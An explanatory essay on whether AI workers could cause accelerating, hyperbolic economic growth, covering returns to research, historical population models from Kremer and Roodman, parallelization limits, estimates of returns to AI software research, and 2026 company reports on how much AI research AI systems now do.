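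Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* poses a bigger problem for the loop. It suggests that productivity growth may have slowed because ideas have become harder to sell. According to EIG, a US policy institute, a huge supply of AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs if lower gains per researcher are the main constraint, but it may do less good if the constraint lies elsewhere.

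Since Bloom and colleagues measure productivity across the economy, their estimate already includes any losses between the laboratory and the market. But it is an average over a period in which research effort grew by only 4.3% a year. If customers and firms can adopt new methods only at a limited rate, r could be much lower when research grows by 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to theories in which institutions, such as property rights and courts, are the more fundamental cause of growth. They still regard the semi-endogenous argument as moderately strong evidence that AI workers would cause explosive growth.

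### From 30% growth to the singularity

The size of r determines how soon acceleration becomes noticeable. With λ = 1, φ = 3.1, d = 1 and no depreciation, the stock of machines grows at the rate s × A, the saving rate times productivity. We still need to find how fast productivity rises as the economy expands.

With these values, the law of idea production becomes

growth of A ∝ A^(−3.1) × A × K

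because the research budget is a fixed share of output, A × K. The stock of machines grows in proportion to A. Dividing one growth rate by the other leaves K/A^3.1. If K gets ahead of A^3.1, research speeds up relative to investment and productivity catches up. If A^3.1 gets ahead, research slows down. The economy therefore settles on a path where A^3.1 rises in proportion to K, so that

A ∝ K^0.32

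Y = A × K ∝ K^1.32

growth rate ∝ A ∝ Y^(0.32/1.32) = Y^0.24

This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = 0.24. An economy growing by 30% a year on this path reaches its singularity after 1/(0.24 × 0.30) ≈ 14 years.

The acceleration makes little difference in the first few years. After five years, the growth rate has risen from 30% to 47%, and output is 6.5 times its starting level, compared with 4.5 times if growth had stayed at 30% (both compounded continuously). After ten years, the growth rate is 112%, and output is 220 times its starting level instead of 20 times. The growth rate takes almost seven years to double from 30% to 60%, then about three and a half years to double again.

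On this path, better technology directly provides about 7 of the initial 30 percentage points of growth, and additional machines provide the other 23. Technology might contribute less at first in a newly automated economy. If productivity were growing by only 1.5% a year, as it has in the United States, and additional machines provided the rest of the 30%, research would first have to catch up, and the singularity would be about 16 years away.

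Lower returns to scale lengthen the wait much more. If λ = 1, the earlier formula for economies of scale, in which dY/dt rises as Y^(2 − 1/d), also applies here with d replaced by r + d. In this sense, the returns to research add to those from physical expansion. The table uses r = 0.32.

| Physical returns to scale (d) | r + d | ε | Time to the singularity, starting at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
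| 1.0 | 1.32 | 0.24 | 14 years |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 0.18 | 18 years |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.11 | 31 years |
| 0.7 | 1.02 | 0.02 | about 150 years |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | none | never; growth slows |

An economy with d = 0.7 passes the test for hyperbolic growth, but its output would have to double about 45 times before its growth rate doubled once. It would almost certainly run into some physical limit first.

The separate values of λ and φ also affect the date of the singularity, even though only their ratio determines whether growth accelerates. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 1.55, r is still 0.32, but the singularity at d = 1 is 17 years away instead of 14. The starting growth rate matters more, since an economy that began at 3% a year would take 137 years to get there. The cost of AI workers therefore affects both the initial speed of growth and how soon it visibly accelerates.

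### How many researchers can work at once

The worked example extrapolates further from the evidence for λ than for φ. In its first ten years, productivity rises 3.7-fold, about as much as it would have in the United States from 1930 to 2015 at 1.5% a year. The assumption that ideas keep getting harder to find at the same pace therefore covers no wider a range of progress than Bloom and colleagues measured. But research effort rises 220-fold in those ten years. It takes a little over seven years to pass the 23-fold increase that took the United States about seventy.

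Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, doubts that λ would stay constant through such an increase. A constant λ implies that technology can advance at any speed if there are enough researchers, however small λ is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, and more people cannot eliminate the time these steps take.

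The property of ideas that makes the loop strong also causes the difficulty. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that do identical work produce only one discovery between them. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

AI research has this problem too, because some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run in parallel, but shortening a chain of dependent steps would require faster chips or some other technical advance. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating one another's plans. They could not get around this by trying every possible model at once, because even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there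 would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the tools and methods that let researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example, and an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once would be another. In his model, effective research effort equals the research inputs available or the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. Adding researchers beyond what the technology can use has no effect until it improves.

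Technological progress then depends on how fast this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, Trammell finds that progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential progress, automating research may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

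However, Trammell's essay is about technology, and an economy that copies its machines can accelerate even when technical progress does not. With d = 1, steady technical progress keeps the growth rate rising but does not produce a singularity.

Even a permanent ceiling on research effort would not stop the acceleration completely. With research effort held constant, technology still improves, but more and more slowly. Suppose that φ = 3.1 and that productivity is growing by 2% a year when research effort reaches the ceiling. Over the next fifty years, productivity would rise by 58%, taking the growth rate of the machine stock from 30% to 47% a year. People might well fail to notice this acceleration from one decade to the next.

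Growth also remains hyperbolic if the ceiling rises as any positive power of the economy's size, because this reduces r without making it zero. If usable research effort rises only as the fourth root of output, for example, an economy 16 times larger can use only twice as much research effort. With λ = 1 and φ = 3.1, r falls from 0.32 to 0.08. At d = 1, the singularity is then about 55 years away instead of 14.

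| How the ceiling on usable research behaves | Growth if d = 1 | Growth if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps up with all available research | Hyperbolic, singularity after 14 years | Hyperbolic, singularity after 18 years |
| Rises as the fourth root of output | Hyperbolic, singularity after about 55 years | Slows |
| Lets technology improve at a constant rate | Keeps accelerating, no singularity | Constant, at ten times the rate of technology |
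| Never rises | Accelerates more and more slowly | Slows |

*The dates assume λ = 1, φ = 3.1 and initial growth of 30% a year, before depreciation.*

The limits on parallel research therefore weaken the argument much more when physical returns to scale are below one. At d = 0.9, an economy whose technology improved by 3% a year would settle at 30% annual growth, which would be explosive but still exponential.

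It is hard to tell from past research where the ceiling lies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so historical estimates of r come mostly from times when the ceiling did not matter. The ceiling may also be higher for AI researchers, because new copies can start with everything an earlier copy knew and can share code and experimental records immediately. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in the number who can usefully work together, but a population that keeps doubling could eventually exceed the higher ceiling too.

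Automation could speed up research in ways that do not depend on the number of researchers. AI systems may develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and they would presumably not leave to found a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do. Copies of a model currently share the same biases, but developers might learn to make them more varied. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

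He proposes an experiment to measure the ceiling directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and the same fixed time to work on it. They could then find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and test whether better coordination tools raise it. The hard part is separating the limits on working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, since both make extra agents look less useful.

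## What the history of population and output shows about the feedback

The loop from ideas to output to workers may already have run once, with people as the workers. For most of history, a society that found a way to grow more food ended up with more people, some of whom found further ways to grow food. If this loop was strong enough, world population should have grown faster as it got larger.

### The curve that ended on 13 November 2026

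In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted their hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) explains that they thought human populations could grow faster than exponentially because people communicate and cooperate. They probably meant the exact date they gave for the population becoming infinite as a joke. That date has now passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion.

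On a curve of this kind ε is about one, so the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left. To stay on it, population had to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% in 1993 and 10% in 2016. Actual growth in the 1960s was faster, at about 2% a year, but it peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman reviewed the record in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The population's lead over the curve therefore began to shrink in the early 1970s, and the population fell below the curve in about 1993. The historian Alan MacEachern says in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) that until then the curve had been more accurate than most demographers' forecasts.

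After that the gap became enormous. A hyperbola with the same end date that passes through the 1990 population of 5.3 billion reaches almost 70 billion at the start of 2024. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the United Nations now expects the real population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster and his students had a curve but no economic model behind it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from a farming economy in which people (L) use technology (A) on a fixed amount of land:

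Y = A × L^α

Because the land is fixed, α is less than one, and output per person falls as the population grows.

He then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises whenever income is above a certain level and shrinks whenever it is below. Better technology therefore leads to more people, not richer ones. This agrees with the broad facts in Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*: living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, although technology improved and population grew a great deal. If income per person always returns to the same level, then

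growth of L = growth of A / (1 − α)

Kremer thinks land's share of output, 1 − α, was at most about a third. With a share of one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

The last assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since everyone can use an invention, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

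growth of A = g × L

Here g is the inventiveness of the average person. Putting the two equations together gives

growth of L = g × L / (1 − α)

A population twice as large grows twice as fast, which is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1.

Kremer argues that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is everyone in contact with one another. This is his reply to the objection that the most populous countries have often not been the most inventive. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, most of which Belgians did not invent.

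Kremer tested the equation on estimates of world population going back a million years. His simplest regression gives growth of about 0.52% a year for every billion people alive.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Estimated growth per year | Growth at 0.52% per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1000–500 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1–200 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
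| 1200–1300 | 360 | 0% | 0.19% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800–1850 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900–1920 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule roughly matches the long rise but is badly wrong for many single periods. In the thirteenth century, for instance, the Mongol conquests cancelled out growth elsewhere. Population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates in this regression, but recent decades dominate the result. When Kremer gives more weight to longer periods, the figure drops to 62%. When he estimates ε from the data, he gets values between 0.9 and 1.4.

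Kremer also considers whether existing technology could have sped up further technological progress without population growth. To produce the same population history, the growth rate of technology would have to rise roughly as the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but no such increase occurred. Kremer admits that the relationship could have changed recently, but he finds it simpler to suppose that new technology depends on having people to invent it.

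### Regions cut off by the sea

World population gives only one history to test. Kremer looked for others in regions that lost contact with each other around 10,000 BC, when the ice sheets melted and the sea covered the land bridges between them. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors, so by 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations.

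| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians had boomerangs and stone tools with handles, and Tasmanians had neither. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the people died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the chance of the four surviving regions falling into this order by luck at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

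That is suggestive, but it's only a handful of cases. Larger regions also contain more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so land could have helped for reasons unrelated to the number of inventors. The model also fits the quantities less well than the ranking. It predicts less than a sixth of the American density, and matching the Old World would require population to affect growth about six times as strongly as it does in the regression on world data.

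Tasmania may also show a different effect of population size. Its people once made bone tools and then lost the skill. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* reports that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich concluded from a mathematical model that the population, about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills. Even if a population must be a certain size to keep old techniques, it does not follow that every further doubling speeds up the invention of new ones.

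### Why richer people ended the acceleration

Population goes to infinity in Kremer's simple equation, so he also built a fuller model in which population takes time to respond to income. Because people can have only so many children, accelerating technological progress eventually makes food supply grow faster than population, and income per person starts to rise. Above some level of income, people choose smaller families, which ends the acceleration in the model. Higher wages make time spent raising children more expensive, and parents may prefer to educate a few children well.

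Davidson dates the change to about 1880 in the richest countries. World population growth continued to speed up until the 1960s, because better medicine, hygiene and food kept more children alive in countries where birth rates had not yet fallen. Once birth rates fell there too, more output no longer led to more people anywhere.

The condition for accelerating growth, r + d > 1, indicates how much this matters. The table uses the modern US estimate of r, 0.32. The range for farming comes from Kremer's figures for land's share of output, which run from a third to a tenth.

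| Economy | What grows with output | d | r + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | People and tools, but not land | 0.67 to 0.9 | 0.99 to 1.22 |
| Industrial | Machines, but not people | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fully automated | Machines and AI workers | 1, while land and energy are plentiful | 1.32 |

The industrial figure is well below one, even under the generous assumption that research can grow as fast as output although the number of people cannot.

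The best historical argument for the AI feedback loop is that the same theory explains both the earlier acceleration of growth and the steady growth that followed. Sceptics can point out that growth at the economic frontier has been steady for well over a century, through electricity, computers and the internet. The theory explains this steadiness because more output stopped producing more workers, and AI workers would restore that link. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Davidson argues that it is consistent to expect steady growth while the link is broken and accelerating growth if something repairs it.

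Kremer already knew about falling birth rates when he wrote his model, so its account of the slowdown doesn't count as a successful prediction. The farming row depends on land's share of output. If that share was a third, then with today's returns to research the sum would be just under one, and the farming economy would not have accelerated.

### Roodman's projection to 2047

Roodman studied output instead of population because he considers output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. In his series, world output grows from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The starting figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

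Roodman's model allows the growth rate to rise with output, as in the hyperbolic equation, but adds random shocks, so a plague or a war can set growth back for centuries and a lucky run of inventions can bring it forward. He fitted the model to the data and used it to simulate 10,000 alternative histories. The real series lies mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from 2019, the median simulation reaches a singularity in 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median extends 16 years either side. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still gives 2047.

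The range shows how precisely the data fix the median date. It does not account for how widely individual histories scatter around the median, or for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman tested the equation by fitting the model only to data before a given date and comparing its predictions with the next observation. The model underestimated output in 1820, which was at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and in 1870 and 1913, when output was above the 90th. It overestimated output in all four observations since 1990.

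The size of the second error affects the projected date of the singularity. On the smooth curve that Roodman draws through the data, output is $500 trillion ten years before the singularity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies that ε is about 0.56. In 2019, 28 years before the singularity, output on the curve grows by 6.4% a year. Real output had doubled since 2000, a growth rate of only 3.7% a year. With the same ε, that slower rate would put the singularity in about 2068.

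Even the later date depends on the feedback loop still operating. Roodman's equation has no separate term for population, so it continues the old acceleration past the point when people stopped having more children as they got richer. The equation could become a reasonable description again after full automation, because Roodman derives it from a standard growth model in which output increases every input, including labour and technology. A curve fitted to past output cannot show when full automation might happen.

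Davidson reports that under the model, growth has a 50% chance of reaching 30% a year by 2043, only four years before the median date for the singularity. The gap is short because the hyperbola is so steep.

### Poor data and separate jumps

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that growth accelerated before modern times. He examined several sets of estimates, including recent archaeological ones, and found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming to the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older atlas by McEvedy and Jones, who acknowledged that they had occasionally "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

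Other long series are not much of an independent check. Hanson (2000) uses a world output series that relies on the same population estimates as Kremer's.

An error in a single population estimate could determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. In Kremer's figures, population grows by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% from AD 1 to 1500, so growth speeds up. If the true population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the first rate would be 0.042% and the second 0.034%, so growth would slow down.

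Garfinkel thinks a single change in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola. Hanson proposes several such changes, describing history as a series of exponential "growth modes", each much faster than the one before. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains how this affects forecasts. If growth comes in modes, growth in the present mode should be slower than a hyperbola implies, but a new and much faster mode could begin at some point, making growth explosive but still exponential.

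A commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but objects that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, along with one of the main pieces against it. A series of three exponentials has more parameters than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Yet it fits the period since 1500 badly, and that period has the best data. Kremer's table shows the growth rate rising repeatedly over those centuries rather than jumping once from one steady rate to another.

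The reply is right about the period since 1500, but five centuries of rising growth could be either the end of a very long hyperbola or one drawn-out transition. We would need data from before 1500 to tell which, and the data we have are not good enough. In addition, Garfinkel mainly disputes the strict claim that ε equals one, but any positive ε would give a singularity.

He also finds, perhaps more damagingly, that estimating a key parameter of Kremer's model, r, from more recent data can remove the hyperbolic growth altogether. The estimate depends on how research is measured. Kremer treats everyone as a potential inventor and assumes that technology now grows by 2% a year while population grows by 1%, which makes r equal to two. Bloom and colleagues count spending on research, which has grown much faster than population, and their r is about a third. A farming economy accelerates easily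 with Kremer's value, but with the lower one it may not accelerate at all, depending on how much land matters.

### Growth with technology standing still

This history provides no direct test of what copying alone would do, because output never grew for long while technology stood still. Population and technology rose together, as they must in Kremer's model. If g is zero in that model, nobody invents anything, and the population grows only until it reaches the most the land can support.

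The nearest thing to copying was the settlement of empty land. People who moved into new territory with the tools they already had could multiply at a steady rate until it was full. Kremer suggests that this might explain why growth before 200 BC looks higher than his equation predicts, and Garfinkel suspects that innovation drove less of premodern growth than Kremer's model implies. If they are right, some past growth came from copying, and the evidence for a strong ideas loop is weaker. But settlement gives no reason to expect the growth rate to keep rising.

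The industrial era is no better as a test, because industrial countries got more out of the same labour and capital in 1950 than in 1870. Investment in machines was enormous, but by the mid-twentieth century economists had realised that it could not account for the growth they saw.

History bears on how much technology has to contribute. Farmers could not make more land, so each improvement in technology had to offset the crowding that the last one had caused. An automated economy with land and energy to spare would not have that handicap, so much weaker returns to research would be enough to make its growth accelerate. If the ancient acceleration was real, it happened under harder physical conditions than AI workers would face at first, though probably when useful ideas were easier to find.

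## Whether better AI software can sustain acceleration on fixed hardware

Farmers on a fixed area of land fed more people by getting more food from each field. Similarly, AI developers with a fixed stock of computers could use better software to get more AI work out of each chip. If that work went into improving the software further, AI could speed up its own development without anyone building another machine, the reverse of what happens in the copying economy.

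*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress will be much faster than today. Progress might then keep accelerating, or slow down again as discoveries get harder. If it keeps accelerating, they think far more advanced systems could follow within months on the same computers.

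### The loop on a fixed stock of chips

If AI systems do all the work of improving AI software, the amount of research labour is Z × A, where Z is the fixed stock of computing and A is AI efficiency.

The law of idea production takes the same form for software as for the whole economy. Papers on AI usually write β (beta) instead of φ for how fast ideas get harder to find:

dA/dt ∝ (Z × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

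Z is constant, so this simplifies to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the hyperbolic equation again, with ε = λ − β. The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed one. Here r is measured for AI software alone.

Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. If β = 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 31 months in total. If β = 1.25, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, so the eleventh takes almost two years.

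In an economy that copies its machines at constant returns, any r above zero is enough to sustain acceleration. On fixed hardware, physical expansion contributes nothing (d = 0), so all the extra researchers needed for the next improvement have to come from better software, and r alone must exceed one.

The economy-wide r of about 0.32 would be far too low, but software could still pass the test because returns differ greatly between industries.

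### Estimates of the returns to software research

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has recently improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Their estimates of software progress come from several fields of machine learning and computer science. They find that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put r above one.

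Other researchers have made similar comparisons for single fields. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) did so for language models and computer vision, such as recognising objects in pictures. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) also used computer vision, while Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used chess programs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects their results.

| Study | Software | r (range) | Rise in efficiency before the growth rate doubles |
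|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | 1 to 4 | 2.5-fold if r = 4, never if r = 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 4-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 29-fold |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 64-fold |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | Never; growth slows |

*The last column assumes λ = 1 and, except in the first row, uses the central estimate of r.*

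The central estimates are mostly above one, but three of the five ranges extend below it. If r were only slightly above one, growth would accelerate slowly. At an r of 1.2, efficiency would have to rise 64-fold before its growth rate doubled, and software might run out of possible improvements before then.

These estimates depend heavily on how fast AI efficiency has been rising, and measurements of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated it from the prices of openly available models. After allowing for cheaper chips, they found that the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell by more than two-thirds each year. Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu found a halving time of nine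 months for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

Gundlach and colleagues got a much lower figure by retraining old model designs with and without particular innovations. They found that only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of how much computing went into training, while the rest came from changes whose value depends on scale.

The next table divides each rate by the growth in research effort. Research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies, has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. If it also includes the computing used for experiments, it has grown about 3.2-fold a year.

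| Measure of AI efficiency | Gain per year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given GPQA Diamond score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Computing to train a language model | 2.7-fold | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Computing to train an image classifier | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.80 |

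The average comes from *Efficiency vs Capability*, which gives half the weight to the GPQA figure. The training figures measure the cost of training a model, while the GPQA figure measures the cost of running one, which determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. However, the GPQA figure covers only a small set of models over a short period.

Assuming the average rate, the loop accelerates if staff are the only research input that counts and slows down if experiments count too. Eth and Davidson measure research input by the number of researchers, so they may credit researchers with progress that came partly from extra computing.

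### More researchers or better ones

The model so far treats one excellent researcher as equivalent to some larger number of mediocre ones. By this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability* drops this assumption by dividing AI progress into efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

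Research needs some of every task, and people do the tasks that AI can't. Even unlimited AI labour can therefore raise research output only up to a ceiling, which depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. At the paper's central value for the elasticity of substitution, 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times what the human staff could produce alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. If no task can make up for any other, the ceilings are only 2 times and 10 times.

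Greater capability without greater efficiency also fails to sustain acceleration, because it only spreads the same amount of AI labour over more kinds of task. Acceleration can continue on fixed hardware only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling imposed by the tasks that humans still do.

No published list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates capability from the time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR defines this as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. Bigger training runs account for part of the growth in the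 time horizon, so the paper attributes only 46% of that growth to software.

The resulting capability return is 3.45, far above one, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return is the 1.07 in the table above, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Across random draws of all the inputs from their ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. The result depends mostly on the speed of efficiency gains. Both conditions hold in none of the cases in the slowest fifth and 85% of cases in the fastest fifth.

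The 49% describes the spread of the published evidence, not the probability of a software explosion. The capability return also depends on little data. The estimate of how much research time goes into long tasks comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last for months. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much research lacks.

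Even if both central estimates are right, an efficiency return of 1.07 is barely enough to sustain acceleration. With λ = 1, efficiency would have to rise about 40,000-fold for its growth rate to double. If the return were slightly lower, progress would slow.

*Efficiency vs Capability* may be too pessimistic in some respects. In its model, some research always requires people, so the model cannot represent full automation. If AI became better than the best people at choosing which ideas to pursue, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on one task, although better choices could improve all the work that followed. On the other hand, the model leaves out the computing that experiments use, which may make it too optimistic.

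### How strong the loop was in 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure the self-improvement loop as it works now, while people still do much of the research. They ask whether one round of improvement produces enough extra research to bring about the next.

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI training adds about 4.5 points to the index. They set r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, at one because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself at r = 1, a gain of 4.5 points must double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

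The gain so far has been smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At the time of the older model, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

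In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker, and estimates that it would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. Under the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop that weak would mean that AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Source of the figure | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
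|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | METR survey of technical workers, low end | 2% | 7 times |
| 2-fold | METR survey, high end | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 4-fold | Anthropic staff | 9% | 1.8 times |
| About 12-fold | Needed for a self-sustaining loop | 15% | – |

*Percentages are compounded continuously.*

The two assessments are compatible with the same model, given how little anyone knows about AI's effect on research. The lower rows of the table probably overstate that effect, because AI can speed up a person's work on particular tasks more than it speeds up the research as a whole. Anthropic reported in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI has made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). If so, the loop would have to be at least 3.6 times stronger.

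However, these figures are averages since early 2025, whereas the next step of the loop depends on the value of the next point. If the fourfold gain was real and half of it, a doubling, came with the last four points, each of those points would have been worth 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A software loop that falls short by itself could still contribute to acceleration if growing investment in chips made up the difference.

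Naam's doubts come partly from the gap between tests and real work. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. On actual research tasks at OpenAI, the company's models reached that success rate without help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. If tests exaggerate AI's research ability by a constant factor, this affects the loop's present strength more than how fast capability grows, and the capability return in *Efficiency vs Capability* depends only on the speed of that growth.

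### What AI developers report about their own research

Most direct evidence about AI research comes from the companies that do it, and outsiders cannot check much of it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, meaning that Claude did those tasks from start to finish under human supervision. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* gives the February figure as less than 1%. AI took part in more than 90% of the work when tasks shared with people are included.

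Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task and used Epoch AI's scale to rate how far AI had taken over each. It weighted the tasks by the staff time they took and published only the totals. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part of the work the company measured.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but it measures automation, not research speed. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and the 26% took no human time, the staff could do the remaining 74% about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks would increase this speedup, and time spent supervising Claude would reduce it.

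OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. In mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, whereas before June they had worked fewer total hours than people. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the preceding six months, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

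Agent hours are not equivalent to human hours. If they were, OpenAI's research labour would have quadrupled, but the company warns that research may not speed up as much as such figures suggest. As agents take over some tasks, people spend more of their time on those that are hardest to automate, and these tasks then limit progress.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, Cunningham and colleagues report. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking the code has become the constraint because people still have to review it. Automated review might remove this constraint, but another task would then be the slowest.

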